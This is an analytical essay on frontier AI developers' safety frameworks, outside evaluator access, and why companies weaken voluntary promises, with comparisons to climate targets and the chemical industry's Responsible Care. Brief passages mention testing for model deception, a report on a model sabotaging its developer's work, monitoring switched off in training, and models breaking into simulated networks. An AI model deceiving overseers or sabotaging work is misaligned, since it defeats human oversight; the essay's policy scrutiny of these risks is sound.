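Transluce has published the most detailed terms, which cover a pilot with OpenAI. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

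It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so a body with authority over the company can see what OpenAI removed. The public would still depend on the committee to act on what it learns.

These terms improve on the 2025 contract excerpts in two ways. Transluce has editorial control of its report, within the restrictions it agreed to, whereas the earlier excerpt required OpenAI's written approval. Apollo and Transluce can also explain the conditions they worked under. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot request a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable.

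However, the rule about internal-only models is a serious limitation. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a more capable one that only staff can use, it could publish the first finding but would have to keep the second for the committee. Outsiders would therefore learn less about internal-only models than about released ones, even though they have no other way of studying them.

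### How the pilot compares with Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same view among AI safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

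Apollo must also bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

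OpenAI's answer reasonably defends starting small, since a new employee does not see everything on the first day and a company can justifiably limit visitors' access to trade secrets. But the answer does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before OpenAI had worked out whether it could provide it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting commitments under the White House Accord, a separate pledge, and did not mention Altman's.

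Mowshowitz is also sceptical of Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that writes mainly for the company's researchers gives the public less of an independent check than one that mainly produces a public report.

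By early December, Apollo was publicly dissatisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to investigate training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits could prevent a definitive conclusion. If Apollo's account is right, OpenAI has narrowed even the pilot. Readers know about this only because Apollo kept the right to describe the pilot's conditions.

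### The dismissals in October

Five weeks before announcing the pilot, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

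The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information even when the recipient is a trusted assessor, and an employee can break them with good intentions. Whoever is right, the case matters to assessors because they rely on employees to tell them which records to request. An engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute partly about contact with METR may decide to tell assessors as little as possible.

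If an engineer outside Apollo's list of approved contacts mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off during part of a training run, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing this in any depth. As a result, OpenAI might well learn who had raised it. To publish the claim, Apollo would need a formal statement from OpenAI or evidence of its own, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to provide a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

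The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and it assures approved contacts that they may talk. But the employees with the most uncomfortable information may not be on the list. An assessor would learn more if OpenAI promised in writing not to punish anyone for answering the assessor's questions in good faith.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic tried outside review before version 3.0 of its RSP provided for it. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. A review like this can help even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because a weak argument may fail when the company reuses it for a more capable model.

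When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing similar sabotage reports for all future frontier models that were clearly more capable. It published its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had decided that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research in the policy then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

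Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced mandatory outside review for models that pass its AI research threshold. In its policy updates from then until the end of May, Anthropic did not name any model that had passed the threshold or mention any completed review, whether mandatory or requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

NPR describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic as a report about the company using AI to significantly speed up model development, and says it alarmed some researchers. That finding alone does not show that a model has met the trigger, which depends on the overall pace of AI progress, not on how productive researchers are. Anthropic decides whether the trigger has been met, and a reviewer who disagreed could not make the review mandatory.

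METR's report does show that Anthropic has let outsiders assess a sensitive part of its work even though no public determination required it to.

### Google DeepMind and the government institutes

Google DeepMind's framework says only that it may use outside evaluators, but it has used several. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and the security companies Vaultis and Dreadnode. The announcement did not give the terms, such as how long the testers had or whether Google could edit their findings. OpenAI has disclosed more about the conditions it imposes on outside testers.

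Government institutes have sometimes had better access than private assessors. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

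Its American counterpart, CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but did this attack testing on the released version, so users were briefly exposed to flaws that longer testing before release might have caught.

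The British institute has continued to receive models with their safeguards off. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access and that nobody was defending the network. It also said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, which gives the public an outside check on that rating.

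### What access is worth if a company can end it

OpenAI gave outside assessors more access after it made its written promises more conditional. METR had to rush its tests of o3 while the unconditional promise of 2023 was still in force. Since version 2 of the framework, assessors have received models without safeguards, raw chains of thought and training records. Much of this access came after the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm about it, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without them.

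The access is still narrower in one respect than what OpenAI promised in 2023, because it chose the four organisations in the pilot and agreed on a subject with each.

The assessors' agreements are in some ways more binding than the framework. Unlike an outside reader of the framework, Transluce can hold OpenAI to specific terms, such as the assessor's right to take a dispute to the board committee. But the agreement covers six weeks, after which OpenAI can decline to renew it without changing its safety framework.

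What outside assessors learn can remain useful after their access ends. OpenAI cannot withdraw METR's August report or undo the improvements that reviewers made to the gpt-oss study. An assessor's right to publish what the company refused also gives the company more reason not to refuse, as Apollo's complaint shows. But the assessor has to be willing to use that right against a company whose cooperation it will need again, and METR's footnote suggests that this need can strongly influence people who are trying to be fair.

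Access on these terms therefore works best when the company and the assessor want the same thing, such as finding a hole in a safety filter before an attacker does. It is much less reliable for establishing that the company broke its own rules or misled the public, because that is when the assessor most needs access and the company has the most reason to limit it. The EU Code's ban on retaliating against certain evaluators addresses part of this problem, but a promise of renewed access after a critical report would address it more directly. In early 2027, OpenAI must decide how much further access to give Transluce, and it can then show how it handles such a report.

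## Why promises to outsiders may be easier to cut

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its promise of outside access with a clause that lets it decide when to invite testers. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government. Such cases suggest that a developer is more likely to weaken a promise to outsiders than one about its internal procedures when both contribute equally to safety.

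The condition about equal safety value is essential. A company might promise to tell a government agency when a model crosses a threshold, and also to have a second internal team repeat every dangerous test. If it stops telling the agency because the agency never used the information, it has cut the less useful promise, which would not show that companies treat promises to outsiders worse.

Zhu's data cannot test the claim in this form. Zhu recorded whether each promise became weaker, but not how much it had contributed to safety. Zhu also compares different kinds of promise, but by how often developers failed to identify a change, not by how often they weakened a promise. In a better test, experts would rate how much promises from old frameworks contributed to safety, without being told what happened next, and researchers would then compare what happened to promises with similar ratings.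 Without such a test, the claim depends on a few cases and some plausible mechanisms.

### Five possible mechanisms

A health agency that a developer has promised to warn about dangerous models has no contract to sue under, as a customer would, and may not know that there was anything to report. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) pointed out that American developers could violate their voluntary commitments without real consequence. California has since made some similar duties enforceable, but not promises to notify the federal government.

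If nobody can see a breach, however, the company has little need to delete the promise. Anthropic could have kept its sentence about notifying the government and stopped sending notices. Deletion makes more sense if the company's lawyers worry about a public document that no longer matches what the company does. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have strengthened that worry. The ban was meant to make companies more honest, but it could also encourage them to promise less.

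A promise is harder to remove when many employees' work depends on it. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has stressed how much effort the company's existing safeguards took. By Karnofsky's account, teams had to build filters into the product, respond to customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. A company that dropped a promise to maintain such safeguards would have to reorganise a lot of work. By contrast, one employee could send a notice to a government in an afternoon. If that employee has changed jobs by the time the company next revises its policy, the promise may have no internal owner.

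At OpenAI, it was not always clear who was responsible for a promise. A former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. In April 2025 the company said it had spread its preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The former employee was describing safety procedures in general, though, so OpenAI could lose track of an internal promise in the same way.

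**Burdens and benefits fall on different people.** Outside testing can delay a launch, sharing results with officials makes a leak more likely, and plaintiffs may cite a published admission of risk in a lawsuit. The company bears these burdens, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as a health agency that gains time to prepare. Securing model weights is different because it also protects the company's most valuable property. But many internal safeguards also burden the company for other people's benefit. For example, a filter against biological misuse annoys some paying customers, and most of the people it protects have no connection to the company.

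**The company decides whether a promise's conditions are met.** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained certain risks. In the second of two posts called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic would presumably decide whether its own argument was strong. He concedes that there are also dangers in letting a government decide, which would give it an arbitrary veto over releases.

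This kind of discretion explains how a promise becomes weak better than why a company would delete it. OpenAI, for example, can keep its discretionary clauses on outside testing indefinitely.

**The launch does not depend on keeping the promise.** A company that abolishes an internal sign-off has to rewrite its launch procedure, but it can stop notifying a government and launch as before. OpenAI launched deep research before publishing its system card, which shows that the launch did not have to wait for publication. A company could change this by refusing to launch a model until the report is ready.

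### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these mechanisms might combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping a promise, p the chance that outsiders notice if the company cuts it, and L the company's loss if they do. A company that considered nothing else would cut the promise when:

C > p × L

Suppose keeping the promise costs the company 2, and the company would lose 5 if outsiders noticed the cut. If the chance of their noticing is 0.3, the expected loss from cutting is 1.5, so cutting is cheaper. If the chance is 0.9, the expected loss is 4.5, so keeping the promise is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is 0.4.

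| Invented promise | Yearly cost (C) | Chance of notice (p) | Loss if noticed (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing that few people follow | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Cut |
| Outside testing that many people follow | 2 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Keep |
| A private notice to a government | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Cut |
| A pledge to stop training | 50 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Cut |

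The last two rows show that a company might cut an easy-to-keep promise because hardly anyone cares about it, or a famous one because keeping it has become extremely burdensome. Whether a promise concerns outsiders affects the decision only if it changes one or more of the three numbers.

The company pays C every year but may suffer L only once. If keeping a promise costs 2 a year, the total over three years is 6, so a company facing a single loss of 5 would cut the promise even if outsiders were certain to notice. But the loss may last for years if people stop believing the company's later promises. Voluntary programmes in the climate and chemical industries have a longer record of how companies respond to such pressures.

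The model also leaves out employees who would keep a promise because they think it is right, and companies that drop one without calculating anything.

### Two theories of why companies leave changes out

How likely outsiders are to notice a cut depends partly on what the company tells them. Zhu compared 392 material changes, to promises of all kinds, with developers' published accounts of their revisions. A reader of those accounts alone could clearly identify 36% of the changes. For another 34%, the developer mentioned the general area without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Developers did not mention the remaining 30%. Zhu discusses two theories of organisations that might explain this pattern.

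The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the idea of structural secrecy to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. In a specialised organisation, people in any one part cannot see how far the whole has drifted from its own rules. If this also explains the gaps in changelogs, they arise because the people who write the changelog are those who planned the main changes, and they overlook changes they weren't following. The omissions would be uneven, but companies would not tend to omit removed promises more often than added ones.

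In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed a different idea, decoupling, in which an organisation separates the formal structure it displays from the work it does. On this view, a company that uses its safety framework partly for display is likely to say less about promises it has weakened than about those it has strengthened.

Developers mention a large share of changes only in general terms, which fits structural secrecy, because people who think in broad themes will describe a revision that way. There is also some evidence for decoupling, since developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened promises, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. But they did not mention the change at all for 33% of weakened promises and 30% of strengthened ones. Developers therefore seem about equally likely to mention both kinds of change, but vaguer when they mention weakened promises.

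Even that finding should be treated with some caution. Zhu used language models to help code the changes, and the models disagreed mostly about whether an announcement was clear or vague. Zhu also acknowledges an innocent explanation, that people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new features. An employee who spent months designing Risk Reports will have more to write about them than about a deleted sentence.

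Neither theory directly explains which promises a company will cut. Decoupling might even count against the claim that promises to outsiders are easier to cut. If a promise of outside access is good for a company's image, the company has a reason to leave it in the framework and neglect it in practice. OpenAI did something similar with worst-case testing before April 2025, but then changed the framework to match its practice.

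Structural secrecy could plausibly explain why Anthropic's promise of government notice was deleted. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and a short promise could have disappeared because nobody working on the larger changes was responsible for it. Anthropic has not explained the deletion, so it may equally have been deliberate.

### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic gave three main reasons for restructuring its policy:

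- Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and given priority to competitiveness and growth.
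- The company might be unable to meet its strictest future requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

These are serious reasons to reconsider a pledge to pause, but they do little to explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the government. Anthropic could send a notice without any other company's cooperation. If it could not tell whether a model was dangerous, that uncertainty was a reason to share the evidence with officials, who might have information of their own. Officials can hardly respond to evidence they have not received, even if slow government action could make a notice seem pointless.

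Karnofsky argued more broadly that a company that makes a rigid promise before it understands a risk may later have to choose between breaking the promise and doing something unhelpful. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

This argument supports some promises to outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky sees it as an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because its writers can then describe the risk more honestly. In the illustrative model, Anthropic made it easier to be candid by removing the penalty for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, so it could promise fuller reports while giving up the pledge to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that this probably makes the reports more honest, but they then do less to restrain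 the company.

Karnofsky was more cautious about outside review. He considered it experimental and high-stakes, which is why Anthropic set such a high threshold for making it mandatory. Mowshowitz replies that a review that cannot block a launch is not very risky, so Anthropic could simply start. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that no well-established organisations exist to do this work, and suggests that a promise to work with reviewers would help create them. Karnofsky answers that the promise of mandatory review later already gives potential reviewers reason to expect demand.

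Mowshowitz and GovAI have the better argument about starting reviews early. Anthropic can learn how to run them while the stakes are still modest, and it could limit its promise to one a year. Promising annual reviews would also let outsiders see whether the company was making progress, which they cannot do while the trigger for a review is a capability that Anthropic measures itself.

### OpenAI's reasons for version 2

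OpenAI gave its faster pace of model updates as one reason for version 2. That pace also affects outside testers, because a team that needs three weeks to assess a model cannot examine every update if the company makes them more often than that.

But this is a scheduling problem. OpenAI could have promised outsiders access twice a year, whatever it released, instead of deciding for each deployment whether to involve them. METR's review of several companies in early 2026 did not have to wait for a particular launch. Faster releases are also a poor reason to publish less, since publishing the results of automated tests takes relatively little work.

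In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and it did not use speed as an argument against publishing. The phrase is somewhat clearer than the framework's "major deployments", although OpenAI still decides which models are at the frontier. The promise is in the announcement, not the framework, so OpenAI could abandon it without changing the framework.

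### What critics say about broken promises

In the first of his two posts on version 3.0, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's openness about giving up the pledge to pause but argues that the company still has to answer for breaking it. He says public anger was supposed to enforce the policy. If people forgive every change that comes with a good explanation, a company loses little by making promises it may not keep.

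Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, similarly thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky and others point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but an outsider who hears repeatedly that a promise is binding will reasonably give less weight to a revision clause.

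Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic had already benefited from the impression that its commitments were firm. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, a company can get much of the benefit of a promise when it makes it, while most of the burden comes later, when it has to keep it. The illustrative model leaves this out because it starts after the company has made the promise.

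Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this, saying that he and many colleagues had shown poor judgment in presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. But he disagreed about the effect on regulation. He said the voluntary policy was meant to make laws more likely by showing that such commitments could work, and that trying it had usefully revealed problems with precise thresholds before they became law.

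I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on Karnofsky's account of the changes, objected to Anthropic's use of the political climate as a reason, since a leading developer can influence that climate, for example by having its chief executive tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. GovAI similarly argues that, if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This argument applies especially to promises to governments, because a company that thinks officials are doing too little has more reason to keep them informed.

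These critics focus mainly on the pledge to pause, but their arguments about trust also apply to promises of outside review and publication, because Anthropic is asking people to rely on new promises soon after it abandoned an old one. Habryka says Anthropic should say it "intends" to do these things, not that it has committed to them. That wording would be more accurate, but it would give outsiders even less basis for holding the company to its plans.

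### Evidence against the claim

Journalists, former employees and campaigners watch many promises to outsiders closely. Steven Adler spotted OpenAI's change to its testing of fine-tuned models within a day. Two days after OpenAI announced the pilot, NPR compared the pilot's terms with Sam Altman's promise of access for outside evaluators. Zhu notes that the Midas Project's public log of policy edits includes some that the companies did not announce.

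The Midas Project also looks for missing documents. In September 2026 it said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even if OpenAI complied with the law, the complaint shows that outsiders can check whether a company has published a document, though they cannot check whether it has skipped an internal meeting. Companies may therefore have more reason to keep a promise to publish than a promise about their own procedures.

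Public promises can also gain supporters inside a company. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, colleagues considering changes to the safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This gave the employees working on the safeguards a reason to care about what the company told outsiders.

The strongest counterexample is Anthropic's pledge to pause, which concerned its own training and deployment and was potentially the most expensive promise in the policy. Zhu found that in October 2024 Anthropic weakened a general commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind, promising instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not mention this in its changelog. In February 2026 it also removed a narrower commitment to pause training until security was adequate, and explained why at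 length. It now promises to delay dangerous development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic therefore cut an internal promise quietly at first, much as it later cut the government notice. When it finally abandoned the pledge, it knew the public would notice. *TIME* reported that the company was dropping its central safety pledge, and *The Wall Street Journal* that it was dialling back its commitments. In the same revision, Anthropic added Risk Reports and conditional outside review. If companies generally found it easier to cut promises to outsiders, Anthropic should have kept the internal pledge and cut promises to outsiders instead.

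GovAI gives a reason not to put too much weight on this case. The old policy's exception for less careful competitors already made Anthropic's pledge conditional, and GovAI had thought the company unlikely to pause anyway. On that view, Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. But the pledge still made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation.

The government notice got a very different reception. More than five weeks after version 3.0 appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that the policy's "readiness and notification" commitments seemed to have been removed without replacement. He was probably referring in part to the notice, but he gave the point only one sentence in a long list. At least one outsider therefore seems to have noticed the cut, yet it had almost no consequences for Anthropic. This makes the claim most plausible for private promises to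 governments, which outsiders cannot easily check and few people seem to miss.

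## What happened to voluntary promises in other industries

Only seven AI developers have revised their safety frameworks, so one or two unusual companies can easily distort the overall pattern. Two older cases offer larger samples: corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984. In both, companies made voluntary public promises, reported on their own progress, and could change their minds.

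A company can break a promise or rewrite it. Suppose a developer has promised to publish test results within 30 days of a release. If it takes 60 days, it has missed its deadline, and anyone can point that out. But if it first changes "within 30 days" to "in due course", it can take 60 days without breaking the promise.

### Climate targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects climate information from businesses. Together they produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions.

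| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

CDP asks companies every year about their current targets, and its 2021 survey covered the 2020 financial year. Jiang and colleagues counted an unmet target as failed if the company still reported it in that survey, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting it before then. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so every company in the "disappeared" group was still filling in the survey but no longer mentioned the target.

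Some companies would have met the targets that disappeared. Among the companies whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from reported emissions, 63% would have missed their target and the other 37% would have met it. Some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. The airline Finnair, for example, stopped mentioning its 2020 target and set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The new targets may well be better, but they don't show whether Finnair met the old one.

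Companies that missed their targets suffered little for it. Jiang and colleagues found no significant share price reaction, no increase in environmental shareholder proposals, and no general fall in environmental ratings, although one rating agency, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies announced the targets. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about Anthropic, that a company can get much of the benefit of a promise at the time it makes the promise.

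The press mostly relied on companies to report their own failures. Among companies that missed their targets, only a third of sustainability reports acknowledged the failure, and all three failures that reached the news were among those acknowledged. Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% relative to expectations around the time of the coverage, and FedEx's fell 4.2%. Two cases cannot show that the coverage caused the falls, but they suggest that investors may punish a company more for admitting a failure than for no longer mentioning the target, which would discourage disclosure.

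Public attention seems to have been associated with better results. Companies that received more coverage about greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less often. In countries with a freer press, companies missed and dropped fewer targets. These are only correlations, and companies that expect to do well may seek more coverage.

Companies achieved fewer of their targets in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, because they dropped more of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under greater pressure, dropping a target may harm a company less than missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have reported successes less reliably. If the first explanation is right, a law that punishes companies for breaking promises without regulating when they can remove them could encourage companies to delete their promises.

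### Responsible Care before outside audits

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no specific limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

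Members assessed themselves each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when a developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

King and Lenox could check the programme's results because American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They compared 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and type of product. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began and then improved more slowly than non-members.

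The second finding is less certain than it sounds, because the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left the programme during the period, however, so this test could have missed a real difference. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that the programme slowed it down.

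Companies also chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution were the most likely to join, members could look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, partly by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so such an increase would cancel more than three years of that decline.

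The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates cover the years before the programme required outside audits.

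A voluntary promise can change behaviour even when no outsider enforces it. Promises to prevent explosions may work better than promises to cut routine pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI developers' promises differ in a similar way, since stolen model weights hurt the developer itself, while much of the harm from failing to warn a government falls on others.

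### What certification changed

By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Companies could no longer distinguish themselves by doing what the law already required. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, responded by overhauling the programme. From 2005 it required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, with the audits due by the end of 2007.

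*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. A small benefit is still possible, but these results give no reason to believe in a large one.

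Andrew King was more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credited the industry with responding constructively to his research and said the reforms seemed to be working. He cited a 2005 article that found members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that article appeared in the year certification began, so it could not have measured the results of certification. The later studies are better evidence of its effects.

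Certification may have achieved little because a company could pass the audit and pollute as much as before. Auditors had to establish that the company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the programme did not set an emissions target.

### The chemical industry's public panel

The chemical association also rewrote a promise to outsiders. In a 1996 brochure, it said "the public is directly involved in shaping the initiative" through a Public Advisory Panel. The panel's unpaid members included scientists, environmental campaigners and community leaders. The panel had helped write the codes and had persuaded the industry to take its first step towards outside evaluation.

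Partridge's *Corporate Self-Regulation* describes what happened next from the perspective of a panel member. From 1997 the association held fewer and shorter meetings, and increasingly told the panel about decisions it had already made. In December 2000 it told members it was closing the panel. A replacement group, which was to deal directly with the association's president, lasted until 2006. Partridge is a committed critic of self-regulation, but he praises many of the executives and plant managers he met.

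In its farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) complained that the council had given it selected information and had not used its advice effectively. The council had reduced the panel's role before abolishing it. Anyone who checked only whether the panel existed would have missed this earlier change.

A few years later, the association began requiring certification, in which outside auditors visited plants and checked the management systems specified by the programme. The panel had been able to raise subjects the industry would rather have avoided, such as its lobbying and its position on climate change. Outsiders now had a more clearly defined job but less freedom to choose their own questions, much as happened when OpenAI rewrote its promise of outside access.

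Companies can also switch from one voluntary programme to another. In 2005 a second trade association, SOCMA, which had about 280 members, dropped Responsible Care for a programme of its own. Its president said members wanted more flexibility (*SOCMA makes a momentous move*, Chemical Processing, 2005). The new programme let companies choose among three levels but also required outside verification, so it is hard to call the switch simply a weakening.

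### What carries over to AI developers

| | Climate targets | Responsible Care | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,041 with targets ending in 2020 | 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, in King and Lenox's data | 12, of which seven have issued revisions |
| Measurable outcome | Emissions, as reported by companies | Toxic releases that companies must report by law, and accidents | Publication of reports, and some outside test results; no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
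| Length of record | Company reports from 2010 to 2021 | Studies covering 1987 to 2010 | Since September 2023 |
| Regulation | Varied by country | Environmental and safety laws, which expanded over time | Laws in California and the EU, with New York's to follow in January 2027 |

Neither case shows whether AI developers rewrite their promises unusually often. Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure can't be compared directly with the 31% of companies whose climate targets disappeared, because it leaves out promises that stayed the same, while the climate figure includes companies that kept their targets. Zhu also acknowledges having no comparable figures for other industries.

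The certification studies are most relevant to audits of procedure, such as Anthropic's promised third-party compliance review. Given the chemical industry's experience, such a review might not make the models safer. The studies are much less relevant to outsiders who test a model directly, because these testers can report specific flaws for the company to fix, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute had twice passed its findings about a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on nuclear power, along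 with aviation, for examples of voluntary initiatives that improved safety.

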